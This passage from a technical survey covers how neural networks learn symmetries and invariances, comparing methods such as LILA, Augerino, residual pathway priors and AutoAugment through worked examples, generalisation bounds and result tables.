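Immer and colleagues ran Augerino with the penalty strength from its original paper instead of tuning it for each dataset. This avoids using validation data, but it may understate how well Augerino can perform. Three seeds are enough to detect differences of 5 or 10 points, but not differences of a tenth of a point, such as those between LILA and Augerino on some versions of MNIST.

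### Why a correct symmetry lowers the test error

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved how much a correct symmetry reduces the test error. They split any predictor f into two parts. The first, f̄, is the average of f over the orbit of each input, and the second, f⊥, is what remains. Suppose that the true function is invariant, that every transformed version of an input is equally common, and that the error is the squared difference from the target. Then

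test error of f − test error of f̄ = E[ f⊥(x)² ].

For example, suppose the true value is 1 at two equally common inputs on the same orbit, and f predicts 1.3 and 0.9. The average f̄ predicts 1.1 for both, and f⊥ is 0.2 at the first input and −0.2 at the second. The mean squared error is 0.05 for f and 0.01 for f̄, a difference of 0.2² = 0.04. Under these conditions, averaging never increases the mean squared error, and it reduces it unless the network is already invariant.

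How large f⊥ is depends on the model and the amount of data. Elesedy and Zaidi calculated its expected size for linear regression with d input features, n training examples and noise of variance σ². If the inputs are Gaussian and n is larger than d + 1,

expected gain = σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1),

where dim A is the number of independent directions in which the weights can break the symmetry. With 20 features, invariance to every reordering of the features forces all the weights to be equal, so dim A is 19. Invariance to changing the sign of one feature only forces that feature's weight to zero, so dim A is 1. The table gives the gains for σ² = 1.

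| Training examples | Error above the noise, no symmetry | Gain from reordering symmetry | Gain from sign symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.22 | 2.11 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

A correct symmetry helps here by removing the effect of noise on weights that should not vary. The reordering symmetry removes 95% of the avoidable error at every sample size, but with 1,000 examples there is little avoidable error to remove. When there are fewer examples than features, the formula has a second term that is present even without noise, because the examples no longer determine all the weights. Image networks with far more weights than training images are closer to this case.

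The exact formula holds only for linear models, but the pattern matches LILA's results, where the gain on CIFAR-10 was largest with 1,000 images and on fully rotated images. In a fully rotated dataset, each training image appears at a single angle, so a network without invariance must learn from other images how similar objects look at other angles, while averaging over rotations provides this information directly.

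Other theoretical work measures the benefit by how much less training data a model needs. For a finite group, a common prediction is that a model with the right symmetry needs fewer examples by a factor equal to the number of transformations in the group. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* that invariance reduces the number of examples both kinds of model need by a factor of d^α, where d is the input dimension and α, which is at most 1, depends on the group.

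A symmetry can also make the error fall at a faster rate as data accumulate. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) shows that this happens when the symmetry reduces the dimension of the problem. For instance, a function on the plane that is invariant to rotation depends only on the distance from the centre, so the model has to learn a function of one variable instead of two. By the classical rate for functions with two derivatives, the error then shrinks like n^(−0.8) instead of n^(−0.67), where n is the number of training examples.

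Adly tried to measure the saving directly by counting how many examples each network needed to reach 80% accuracy as n grew. In theory, doubling the group size should halve the number of examples the invariant network needs relative to the plain one. The best estimate was a factor of 2.4, but the more cautious of two confidence intervals included no saving, and a repeat with more closely spaced sample sizes gave an estimate of the opposite sign. Adly calls the study exploratory, and it does not settle whether the predicted factor holds for neural networks.

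### When the symmetry is wrong

Adly's clearest result comes from a network with a false symmetry. Like the invariant network, it averaged over n rotated copies, but with the angles at 0.7 times the correct spacing. It had the same number of weights and used the same amount of computation, yet it performed worse than the network with no symmetry. Each doubling of n multiplied the number of examples it needed, relative to the plain network, by about 1.7. Averaging over copies therefore helps only if the transformations match the labels.

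Real symmetries often hold only in part, and the linear regression example extends to this case. Let a* be the part of the true function that breaks the symmetry. Averaging removes the noisy estimate of a*, but also a* itself, so the expected gain becomes

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1) − E[ a*(x)² ].

Imposing a slightly false symmetry can lower the error on a small dataset and raise it on a large one. Suppose the 20 weights are nearly but not exactly equal, so that E[a*(x)²] is 0.1. Imposing the reordering symmetry still lowers the error by 0.14 with 100 examples, but raises it by 0.08 with 1,000. The break-even point is 211 examples.

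Soft invariance is a compromise between the two. On partially rotated CIFAR-10, LILA could learn a limited range of angles, and it was more accurate than Augerino by 3 points and the plain network by 18. Because η is learned from the data, the range can also narrow when more examples are inconsistent with a wide one.

### Guarantees for data that are not evenly transformed

Elesedy and Zaidi assume that every transformed version of an input is equally common, which is false for most photographs. Beck and Ochs (2026), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, drop this assumption. They use PAC-Bayes bounds, which are upper limits on the error on new data that hold with high probability, for a network with weights drawn at random from a distribution Q. The bound they start from is

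expected error ≤ training error + √( (KL[Q ‖ P] + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

P is a prior over the weights, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The KL term measures how far training has moved Q from P, as it does in the variational bounds on the marginal likelihood. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 7,804, the square-root term in the bound is 0.28.

Beck and Ochs prove that averaging every function over the group never increases the KL term. In their example, the two weights of a linear function have a standard Gaussian prior, and training shifts their mean from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which gives a KL of 1/2. Making the function invariant to swapping its inputs replaces both weights with their average. This moves the mean to (½, ½) and halves the KL to 1/4.

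This alone does not guarantee better predictions, because a false symmetry can raise the training error by more than it lowers the KL. Beck and Ochs add a second result: if the labels have the symmetry, and the loss is convex and unaffected by the group, averaging cannot increase the expected error either. They weight each transformation by how often it occurs in the data, which extends the result to groups with no uniform distribution, such as the group of all translations. But classification error is not a convex loss, so this second guarantee does not strictly cover accuracy.

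They then trained pairs of networks, one with a built-in symmetry and one without. Besides photographs and digits, the datasets include 3D shapes (ModelNet) and simulated particle collisions (Top Tagging), where the task is to recognise traces of top quarks. The last column gives the reduction in test error relative to the network without the symmetry.

| Dataset | Symmetry | Bound on the error | Test error | Reduction in test error |
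|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotations | 0.505 | 21.9% | 5.3% |
| MNIST | rotations and shifts | 0.537 | 24.8% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotations | 0.958 | 72.3% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | rotations and shifts | 1.332 | 94.5% | 1.5% |
| ModelNet | 3D rotations | 0.938 | 86.8% | 2.0% |
| ModelNet | scaling | 0.525 | 42.4% | 41.5% |
| Top Tagging | Lorentz transformations | 0.591 | 41.9% | 3.8% |

Lorentz transformations are the changes of viewpoint in special relativity, including rotations and changes of speed. The symmetric network had a smaller error bound and a lower test error in every row. The bound for CIFAR-100 exceeds 1, though, so it guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

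The networks are also far less accurate than ordinary ones. Beck and Ochs trained them to minimise the bound, with random noise in the weights, and the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 72% of images, while LILA's ResNet misclassified about 20% of fully rotated images. The modest reductions in the table may therefore be a poor guide to well-trained networks. These symmetries were also chosen by hand.

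Learning the invariance adds a penalty to such a bound. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, proposed PAC-Bayes bounds for invariant models and for models trained with augmentation, and Matymov and colleagues derived one for learned augmentation. The KL term in their bound has one part for the weights and another for η. With only six invariance parameters, the second part should be tiny next to the first, which ran into the thousands for most of the networks that Beck and Ochs trained. Matymov and colleagues also show that averaging probabilities gives a tighter bound than ordinary augmentation if the KL terms are about equal. This compares only upper bounds, so it does not prove that the test error will be lower.

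### Molecules and moving bodies

Physical systems often have exact symmetries, so they are a natural application for learned invariance, as van der Ouderaa and colleagues showed with three oscillating bodies. *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) applied a different method to molecular properties, image classification and the motion of interacting bodies.

LILA learns how strongly to apply six fixed generator matrices, whereas LieAugmenter learns the entries of its matrices. LieAugmenter's training loss adds the error on the original examples to the error on about ten transformed copies of each, without averaging the network's outputs over the copies. When the task is equivariant, as with the positions of moving bodies, LieAugmenter also transforms the targets. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that, with unlimited noise-free data and under certain conditions, the best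 solution contains only true symmetries.

The training loss alone may select no symmetry, because a transformation that does nothing causes no error. LieAugmenter overcomes this common obstacle by penalizing transformed copies that resemble the original. The paper reports that LieAugmenter outperformed the baselines on all three kinds of task and can reveal when a dataset has no continuous symmetry. Like LILA, it cannot learn reflections, because no gradual change turns an object into its mirror image.

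A learned or built-in symmetry can add less when augmentation already makes an ordinary network nearly symmetric. Shen and colleagues studied molecular tasks such as predicting forces and generating structures, and found that imperfect symmetry soon accounted for 2% or less of the held-out loss. For squared error, this share corresponds to Elesedy and Zaidi's f⊥, so averaging one of these trained networks over all rotations could reduce its loss by at most about 2%. This measure does not capture another possible benefit, which is that a network with built-in symmetry might learn the rest of the task from fewer molecules.

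## Can a network choose the equivariance of each layer?

LILA makes the whole network invariant by averaging its outputs over transformed copies of the input, which takes 20 or more runs of the network for each prediction and leaves the layers as they are. A convolutional network needs only one run because each of its layers is equivariant to shifts. Equivariant layers also apply the symmetry to parts of an image. A filter that responds to an eye does so anywhere in the image, even if the rest of the face has moved differently. Shifted copies of the image cover only cases where everything moves together.

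The right equivariance can differ between layers. Many convolutional networks end with fully connected layers, which let the output depend on where something is. If each of eight layers can be either convolutional or fully connected, there are 256 combinations to compare.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that a network equivariant from input to output can be written with equivariant layers, provided that its function determines its weights up to trivial rearrangements. The paper illustrates this with small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. In those with a tanh nonlinearity, most first-layer filters were either left-right symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the opposite sign. Mirroring the image then only reorders the layer's outputs and flips some signs.

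### A convolution plus a free path

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, proposed a layer that can be equivariant to any degree. It adds the outputs of two paths:

y = (F + C) x.

F, the free path, is the weight matrix of a fully connected layer, and C, the second path, is the matrix of a convolution. F alone can represent every convolution, so adding C changes only which functions are probable under the prior.

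The prior gives each weight in F a variance σ_F² and each shared weight in C a variance σ_C². Take two weights that a convolution would force to be equal. In the relaxed layer, each is the sum of the same shared part and its own free part, so their prior correlation is

σ_C² / (σ_C² + σ_F²).

If σ_F² is zero, the correlation is 1 and the layer is strictly equivariant. If σ_C² is zero, the weights are independent, as in an ordinary fully connected layer.

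The prior favours equivariance even when the two variances are equal. Suppose both variances are 1 and the two weights need to equal 1. The training penalty from the prior is smallest when the shared part is 2/3 and the free part of each weight is 1/3, which gives a penalty of 0.33. If the weights need to be 1 and −1, the best shared part is 0 and the penalty is 1.

Finzi and colleagues set the variances by hand. For simulated physical systems, they used 100,000 for the equivariant path and 1 for the free one. The relaxed network matched a strictly equivariant one when the symmetry was exact and an unconstrained one when the symmetry was wrong. It beat both when the symmetry held only partly, as when wind acted on a double pendulum. On CIFAR-10 it misclassified 12.6% of the test images, compared with 12.0% for a convolutional network and 37.6% for a fully connected one. They found that the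 results depended little on the exact variances as long as the equivariant path's variance was large enough.

### Learning the variances

The training objective can't be used to choose σ_F², the prior variance of the free weights. It includes the log prior of these weights, which has a term −(P/2) log σ_F² for P weights. When the weights are all zero, this term grows without limit as σ_F² shrinks, so maximising over the weights and the variance together removes the free path whether or not the symmetry holds. If the term is dropped, a larger σ_F² only weakens the penalty on the weights, so σ_F² grows until the objective no longer favours equivariance.

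The marginal likelihood avoids both failures because it averages over the weights. A small example shows how. Suppose two weights that a convolution would tie have been measured with noise of variance 0.1. The marginal likelihood is then exact, and it is highest at these variances:

| Measured weights | Best σ_C² (shared) | Best σ_F² (free) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.025 |
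| (1, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.90 |

When the measurements agree, the free path switches off. When they contradict each other, the shared path does.

In a 2023 paper on layer-wise equivariance, van der Ouderaa and colleagues applied this principle to deep networks. They gave each layer its own pair of variances, treated these as the hyperparameters η, and adjusted them by gradient steps on the Laplace estimate.

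### Making the free path affordable

Their CIFAR-10 network has 0.3 million weights with convolutions and 133.6 million with fully connected layers, so adding a full free path to each layer makes the network hundreds of times larger. They reduced this by splitting each free weight into two factors:

F(c′, c, x′, y′, x, y) = θ₁(c′, c, x′, y′) · θ₂(c′, c, x, y).

Here c and c′ are the input and output channels, and (x, y) and (x′, y′) are the input and output positions. This leaves 2C′CXY weights. The fully connected layer from the earlier example shrinks from about 50 million weights to 98,304, and the whole CIFAR-10 network from 133.6 million to 1.5 million.

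For each pair of channels, the factored path reduces the input channel to a single weighted sum and then spreads that number over the output positions. This is enough to detect location, because weights that are positive on the left and negative on the right turn an object's position into a number. But the path cannot copy an image, so it no longer includes convolutions as a special case.

A second technique, sparsification, describes each set of spatial weights as a sum of a few bell-shaped bumps:

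weight at position p = Σⱼ uⱼ exp( −ω² ‖p − zⱼ‖² ).

The layer learns the height uⱼ and the centre zⱼ of each bump. The parameter ω sets how narrow the bumps are. If ω is zero in the free path, that path's weights are the same at every position and the layer is again equivariant. The prior that controls equivariance can therefore apply either to the heights or to ω.

The Laplace estimate also needs KFAC matrices for the new layers. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues treat a factored path as two matrix multiplications in a row, each with its own pair of small KFAC matrices. As in LILA, they approximate a sum of products by a product of sums, here over channels. For sparsified layers, they project the full layer's KFAC matrices onto the bumps.

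### Digits in four quadrants

Their first test used MNIST digits placed at random in one quadrant of a larger image. One task was to name the digit, so the correct label did not depend on position. The other was to name both the digit and the quadrant, which gives 40 classes. All the networks below learned their prior variances from the Laplace estimate.

| Task | Fully connected | Convolutional | Learned equivariance |
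|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 97.04% | 99.23% | 98.86% |
| Digit and quadrant | 95.46% | 24.50% | 99.00% |

The convolutional network scored 24.5% on the second task, which is what a network would score if it recognised the digit and guessed the quadrant. The network with factored relaxed layers did well on both tasks with 1.8 million weights, compared with 112.7 million for the fully connected network. Its flexibility made it slightly less accurate on the first task, where it made about 50% more errors than the convolutional network.

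### What the layers became on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, van der Ouderaa and colleagues trained each type of network twice, once with all prior variances fixed at 1 and once with variances learned from the Laplace estimate. The last column is the negative log marginal likelihood from that estimate, so lower is better.

| Layers | Weights | Accuracy, fixed variances | Accuracy, learned variances | Negative log marginal likelihood |
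|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 133.6M | 64.42% | 52.36% | 1.896 |
| Convolution | 0.3M | 82.81% | 84.07% | 1.022 |
| Both | 133.9M | 76.93% | 83.32% | 1.019 |
| Factored fully connected | 1.5M | 50.47% | 53.38% | 2.119 |
| Factored, plus convolution | 1.8M | 81.61% | 83.92% | 1.277 |
| Sparse fully connected, prior on heights | 0.8M | 50.21% | 46.18% | 1.926 |
| Sparse convolution, prior on heights | 0.2M | 82.53% | 81.29% | 1.037 |
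| Both sparse, prior on heights | 1.0M | 58.80% | 81.55% | 0.978 |
| Sparse fully connected, prior on ω | 0.8M | 49.69% | 52.22% | 1.813 |
| Sparse convolution, prior on ω | 0.2M | 81.84% | 81.20% | 1.055 |
| Both sparse, prior on ω | 1.0M | 77.97% | 80.63% | 1.067 |

Learning the variances made every network with two paths 2 to 23 percentage points more accurate and brought it within a point of the matching convolutional network. Finzi and colleagues had come equally close to their convolutional network with variances set by hand. The table's fixed value of 1 was clearly a poor choice, so the advantage of the marginal likelihood here is that nobody has to find good variances by hand.

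The learned variances show which path each layer used. In the network with full-size paths, the prior precision of the free path rose above 2.7 million in seven of the eight layers listed. This confines the free weights to values around 0.0006 or smaller, so these layers are convolutions in practice. The seventh layer instead relied on the free path, with a precision of 636 for that path and 31 million for the convolution. The layers that did not become convolutional were always near the end of the network, where designers have long placed fully connected layers. By that stage the feature maps have only a few positions, which the layer can use to keep information about location.

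The program trained the network for 4,000 epochs and updated the variances every five epochs after the first ten. During the weight updates, it shifted the images at random by up to 4 pixels and flipped some of them, but it computed the Laplace estimate on unaltered images. The shifts train the network to depend little on position, so it did not discover convolution from the original images alone. The experiment doesn't show how much the shifts contributed.

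### Choosing between shifts and rotations

The same construction allows more than two paths, and Van der Ouderaa and colleagues added one that is equivariant to both shifts and quarter turns. They cut the number of channels per path by a factor of five to limit the network's size. To measure how much a layer used each path, they computed the fraction of the path's weights that the data determine, and then each path's share of the total. The table gives the average share over the layers.

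| Dataset | Accuracy, fixed variances | Accuracy, learned variances | Free | Shifts | Shifts and quarter turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.59% | 99.21% | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| Translated MNIST | 90.78% | 98.27% | 0% | 23% | 77% |
| Rotated MNIST | 91.02% | 95.55% | 8% | 8% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.33% | 80.94% | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| Rotated CIFAR-10 | 48.30% | 55.68% | 4% | 14% | 82% |

As expected, the rotation path had a larger share on the rotated versions of both datasets. Its average share rose from 56% to 82% on CIFAR-10, but only from 75% to 83% on MNIST, so a large share is weak evidence that a dataset has rotation symmetry. The share also varied widely between layers, from 1% to 100% on the original MNIST digits.

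The learned network's accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 is low. In a separate comparison, the same paper reports 73.7% for a network with quarter-turn equivariance built into every layer and 57.9% for an ordinary convolutional network. Both had five times as many channels as the learned network, which may explain much of the gap, but the learned network's results did not show the benefit that a correct symmetry can bring.

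### Where the estimate and the accuracy disagree

The CIFAR-10 table also tests whether the estimate picks the most accurate network. The estimate clearly separates networks with a convolutional path, which score between 0.98 and 1.28, from those without one, which score 1.81 or worse. Across all eleven networks, its rank correlation with test accuracy is 0.75.

Among the seven networks with a convolutional path, it falls to 0.25. The network with the best estimate, 0.978, combines the two sparse paths and reaches 81.6% accuracy, while plain convolution has an estimate of 1.022 and reaches 84.1%. The factored network with a convolutional path is almost as accurate as plain convolution, at 83.9%, but its estimate is much worse, at 1.277. Choosing by the estimate would thus have found the right kind of layer, but the chosen network would have been 2.5 percentage points less accurate than plain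 convolution.

The fully connected network failed more seriously. Its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 52.4% when it learned its variances, although its predicted probabilities improved. The average negative log probability of the correct test label fell from 2.42 to 1.32, while guessing all ten classes with equal probability would give 2.30. With fixed variances, the network was so overconfident that its probabilities were worse than a uniform guess. The learned prior corrected this, but apparently by restricting the weights so strongly that the network also classified fewer images correctly. In 2021, however, the same kind of training had raised the accuracy of a fully connected network on FashionMNIST.

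One possible cause is the simplified curvature. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, studied a related problem in linear regression, where the exact answer can be computed for comparison. They learned the signal and noise variances by maximising a variational lower bound on the marginal likelihood. They proved that if the approximate posterior ignores correlations between weights, each update attributes too much of the data to noise and too little to signal, so the model underfits.

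Redundant weights make the effect large. Suppose 100 weights all multiply the same feature, with one training example and equal signal and noise variances. Only the sum of the weights affects the prediction, and the data determine it well, so its exact posterior variance is 0.99. An approximation that treats the weights as independent can't represent this constraint on their sum and gives a variance of 50. A fully connected image network has many redundant weights. But KFAC keeps many of the correlations within a layer, and the proof concerns a different approximation, so this is only a candidate explanation.

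### Later methods for choosing layer structure

Learning prior variances can also help identify single neurons to remove. *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (Dhahri, Immer and colleagues, 2024) uses the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood to learn a separate prior precision (inverse variance) for each neuron or channel, or even for each weight. The precision for a neuron or channel applies to its incoming and outgoing weights. Weights that are not needed to fit the data shrink towards zero and can then be deleted.

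They deleted the 95% of a ResNet's weights with the smallest absolute values. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 81.8% for the network trained this way and 32.9% for one with ordinary training. They also tried ranking the weights by their squared size times their posterior precision, which the Laplace approximation has already computed. With this ranking, the accuracies rose to 90.0% and 37.5%. Using one precision per weight can mean millions of hyperparameters, which risks overfitting, but accuracy on new images remained high.

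Other work, such as *Noether's Razor*, selects structure with variational bounds. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues kept correlations between the weights within a layer in their approximate posterior to make the bound tight enough for choosing symmetries in deep networks. *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) compares candidate architectures with a Laplace formula, but takes the determinant from a posterior that treats all weights as independent. Harvey and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about rankings that rely on this independence assumption.

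Errica, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Width Neural Networks*, learn how many neurons each layer has. They multiply each neuron by an importance factor that decreases along the layer, and cut the layer off where the remaining importance is negligible. Gradient descent adjusts how fast the importance falls. These networks were about as accurate as networks of fixed width, and harder tasks led to wider layers. They start from a lower bound on the marginal likelihood but evaluate it only at the average weights, which leaves the training loss plus penalties from the priors. The objective therefore lacks the curvature term that favours invariance in the Laplace estimate.

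Some recent methods learn the equivariance of each layer without the marginal likelihood. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) learns a probability distribution over transformations for each layer, and *Learning Symmetries via Weight-Sharing with Doubly Stochastic Tensors* (2024) learns which weights a layer should share.

*Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues, 2026) sets each layer's equivariance directly from the symmetry of the training data. Each layer combines an equivariant path with free paths, whose strengths change during training. The method evaluates a learned function on the layer's input and target, then subtracts the function's average value on transformed versions of that pair. The strength of a free path depends on a running average of this difference. If transformed pairs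 are as common as the originals, the differences average to zero and the free path fades out. For 3D rotations, checking two rotations is enough, because repeating and combining them comes arbitrarily close to every other rotation.

They prove that the final strength can't exceed a measure of how far the data are from symmetric. This caps the relaxation, and the training loss chooses the level below the cap. On ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes in 40 classes, they compared the method with a strictly equivariant network and with a residual pathway prior:

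| Shapes | Strictly equivariant | Residual pathway prior | Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly rotated | 68% | 77% | 80% |
| All in the same orientation | 68% | 89% | 90% |

When all the shapes have the same orientation, strict equivariance discards useful information. When the shapes are randomly rotated, the symmetry is correct, yet relaxing it still raised accuracy. This is consistent with strict constraints making a network harder to train, which is a separate issue from choosing the right symmetry. In both cases, most of the improvement came from having a free path, and the learned strengths added 1 to 3 points.

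## How do penalties, validation data and meta-learning compare as ways of choosing?

When two networks fit the training data equally well, the marginal likelihood chooses between them by averaging over the weights. Penalty methods instead add a reward for invariance to the training loss, validation compares settings on examples not used to fit the weights, and meta-learning learns structure that helps on many related tasks. These methods do not require integrating over the weights or computing LILA's determinant, but they need a well-chosen reward, spare data and a supply of tasks, respectively.

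### A reward for wider transformations

Augerino averages a network over transformed copies of its input, as LILA does. Benton and colleagues train the weights and the invariance parameters η together by minimising

E[ loss on a transformed copy ] − λ‖η‖²,

where ‖η‖² is the sum of the squared invariance parameters and λ sets the strength of the reward. Because Augerino averages the loss and not the outputs, one random copy per image is enough during training, and a step costs about as much as a step with ordinary augmentation.

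The reward works when the loss is nearly flat within the true range of an invariance and steep beyond it. Suppose the labels stay correct for rotations of up to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. The loss rises by 0.001 per radian below this limit and by 1 per radian above it. The small rise below the limit comes from noise added by the random copies. The slope of the reward is 2λη, which is 1.57λ at the limit, so the learned range stops at 45 degrees for any λ between 0.0006 and 0.64. The range also has to start above zero, because the slope of the reward is zero at a range of zero. Benton and colleagues ensure this by writing each parameter as log(1 + exp(z)) and learning z.

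The experiments by Benton and colleagues are consistent with this. On the Mario and Iggy images, whose labels stay the same under tilts of up to 45 degrees, the learned range settled near the right width whether it started too narrow, too wide or about right. On faces labelled with their angle of rotation, where any added rotation makes the label wrong, the range shrank from 1 radian to 0.003 within 200 epochs. On rotated MNIST the network reached 98.9% accuracy. They tried λ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and concluded that the choice hardly matters.

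On CIFAR-10 they also compared Augerino with augmentation that a person or a search procedure had chosen:

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 90.60% |
| Fixed, commonly used augmentation | 92.64% |
| Fast AutoAugment (a search using validation data) | 92.65% |
| Augerino, one copy per image | 92.22% |
| Augerino, four copies per image | 93.81% |

Augerino beats the fixed recipe only when it averages over several copies. With one copy it does slightly worse, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation at test time rather than from a better choice of transformations.

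Rotating or shifting a molecule does not change its energy levels, so the correct invariances are known in a test on molecules. For one of these levels, a network with no built-in symmetry had an average error of 52.7 meV without augmentation, 38.3 with Augerino and 36.5 with random rotations and shifts chosen by hand. The hand-chosen transformations also gave the lowest error in the three other comparisons, which covered a second energy level and a network with built-in equivariance to shifts. Augerino achieved most, but not all, of the improvement that came from knowing the physics.

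### Where the reward fails

Immer and colleagues describe two situations in which Augerino fails and LILA does not. In one, the training data were MNIST digits rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction. Augerino had difficulty learning this partial rotation, and what it learned depended on whether its penalty weight λ was 0.01, 0.1 or 1. LILA has no such setting and learned the right range. Choosing λ properly would require validation data, which Augerino was meant to make unnecessary.

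This result is compatible with the finding that λ hardly matters, because the two groups used different data and Immer and colleagues also tried a λ ten times larger. If the loss beyond 45 degrees in the example above rose by 0.02 per radian instead of 1, λ would have to lie between 0.0006 and 0.013, and only 0.01 would work among the three values that Benton and colleagues tried. Digits probably resemble this case more than Mario and Iggy do, since most digits remain recognisable at any angle and a flexible network can fit the few ambiguous ones.

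The other failure is that the effect of the penalty depends on how the invariance is parameterised. Let ζ = 1/η, so that a rotation limit of 0.785 radians becomes ζ = 1.27. The set of possible models is the same, but a reward for large ζ now pushes the rotation limit towards zero. The marginal likelihood is a property of the model, so a model with a limit of 0.785 radians has the same marginal likelihood under either parameterisation, and the maximum stays at the same model. On the partly rotated digits, Immer and colleagues found that LILA learned the correct rotation with both η and 1/η, while Augerino did not.

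Benton and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They remark that rewarding the volume of the set of transformations, measured in a way that respects the group, would make geometric sense, but that the simple sum of squares was good enough in practice. The change to 1/η would not affect a reward for volume, because volume depends on the transformations themselves, but the reward would still need a strength λ.

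When there are only six parameters and each has an obvious meaning, a person is unlikely to choose 1/η by accident. The problem becomes serious for richer augmentation distributions. Mlodozeniec, Reisser and Louizos (2023), in *Hyperparameter Optimization through Neural Network Partitioning*, give the example of a neural network that generates the transformed copies. No single weight in that network controls the amount of invariance, so it is unclear what to reward. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) is a simpler extension of Augerino that uses several layers of transformations and learns both which transformations to use and how wide their ranges should be.

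### Constraints in place of fixed penalties

More recent methods start from a specified symmetry and control how closely the network follows it. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) separates the part of the model that has the symmetry from the part that breaks it, and penalises the two with different strengths, which a person still has to set. In a test on points arranged in rings, a stronger penalty on the symmetry-breaking part made the decision boundary more nearly circular. When the rings were distorted, the network departed from exact invariance only as far as needed to fit them.

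*Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) adjusts the strengths during training. Each layer i has a number γᵢ that measures its deviation from equivariance, and γᵢ = 0 makes the layer exactly equivariant. For data with an exact symmetry, the method solves

max over μ, min over θ and γ: training loss + Σᵢ μᵢγᵢ.

The multipliers μᵢ act as penalty strengths, and each μᵢ keeps changing until γᵢ reaches zero. Suppose there is one layer and the training loss is (γ − 1)², which is lowest at γ = 1. With the penalty, the best γ is 1 − μ/2. If each round adds the current γ to μ, μ goes through 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2, while γ shrinks from 1 towards 0. The network can therefore pass through non-equivariant settings on its way to an equivariant one, which may help it avoid the spurious minima that strict constraints can create.

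The final multiplier, 2 in this example, is the rate at which the training loss would fall if γ could move away from zero, so a value near zero means that relaxing the constraint would barely reduce the loss. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022), which imposes invariance as a constraint and adapts the augmentation distribution during training, also reports that the multiplier gives insight into the resulting distribution. But the multiplier only measures the effect on the training loss. A flexible network can fit the data almost as well under a false symmetry as under a true one, and the multiplier would then be small in both cases. The constraint γᵢ = 0 also makes the network equivariant whatever the multiplier's value, so a person has to decide in advance that the symmetry holds.

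### Searching with validation data

Validation data provide a more direct way to choose, since a useful invariance lowers the error on examples that were not used to fit the weights. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018), the best-known method of this kind, searches for an augmentation policy made of five sub-policies, each with two image operations applied in sequence. Each operation is one of 16, including rotation, shear, shifts and changes of colour, and has one of 10 strengths and one of 11 probabilities of being used. This gives (16 × 10 × 11)¹⁰, or about 3 × 10³², possible policies.

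A second network, the controller, proposes a policy. The program trains a small image classifier from scratch with that policy and measures its accuracy on validation images. Since this accuracy has no gradient with respect to the policy, reinforcement learning trains the controller to favor policies similar to the successful ones. The controller tries about 15,000 policies per dataset, and the final policy combines the best five.

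For CIFAR-10 the search took 5,000 hours on one graphics processor of the time, about 20 minutes per policy, even though it used only 4,000 of the images. The error rate fell from 2.1%, the best published result in 2018, to 1.5%. For ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, the search took 15,000 hours and reduced the share of images whose correct label was not among the top five guesses from 3.9% to 3.5%. Reusing the ImageNet policy on photographs of car models lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points without a new search.

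On CIFAR-10, the search mostly chose changes of colour and contrast and rarely chose shear. Geometric invariances may still be useful there, because the standard recipe, which was always applied, already included mirror images and small shifts. The result does show how much a person's list of candidates matters. The six geometric parameters that LILA and Augerino use in the main comparisons include none of the operations the search chose most often, although Benton and colleagues also learned ranges for brightness and contrast in a separate test.

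### Gradients of the validation loss

Thousands of training runs are unnecessary if the program can compute how the validation loss responds to a small change in the hyperparameters. That response has two parts. If L_V is the validation loss, L_T the training loss and θ* the weights that minimise L_T, then

dL_V/dη = ∂L_V/∂η + (∂L_V/∂θ) (dθ*/dη).

The first part is the direct effect of η on the predictions, and the second is the effect through the weights, which would have come out differently under another η. For weight decay the direct effect is zero, because weight decay influences predictions only by changing the weights. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, compute the indirect effect from the implicit function theorem:

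dθ*/dη = −H⁻¹ ∂²L_T/∂θ∂η,

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. The formula follows from the fact that the gradient of L_T is zero at θ* and must stay zero as η changes.

For a model with one weight and weight decay δ, let L_T = ½(θ − 2)² + ½δθ² and L_V = ½(θ − 1)². At δ = 0.25 the best weight is 1.6, H is 1.25 and the mixed derivative is 1.6, so θ* changes at a rate of −1.6/1.25 = −1.28. The slope of the validation loss is 0.6 × (−1.28) = −0.77, which correctly calls for more weight decay. (The best value is δ = 1.)

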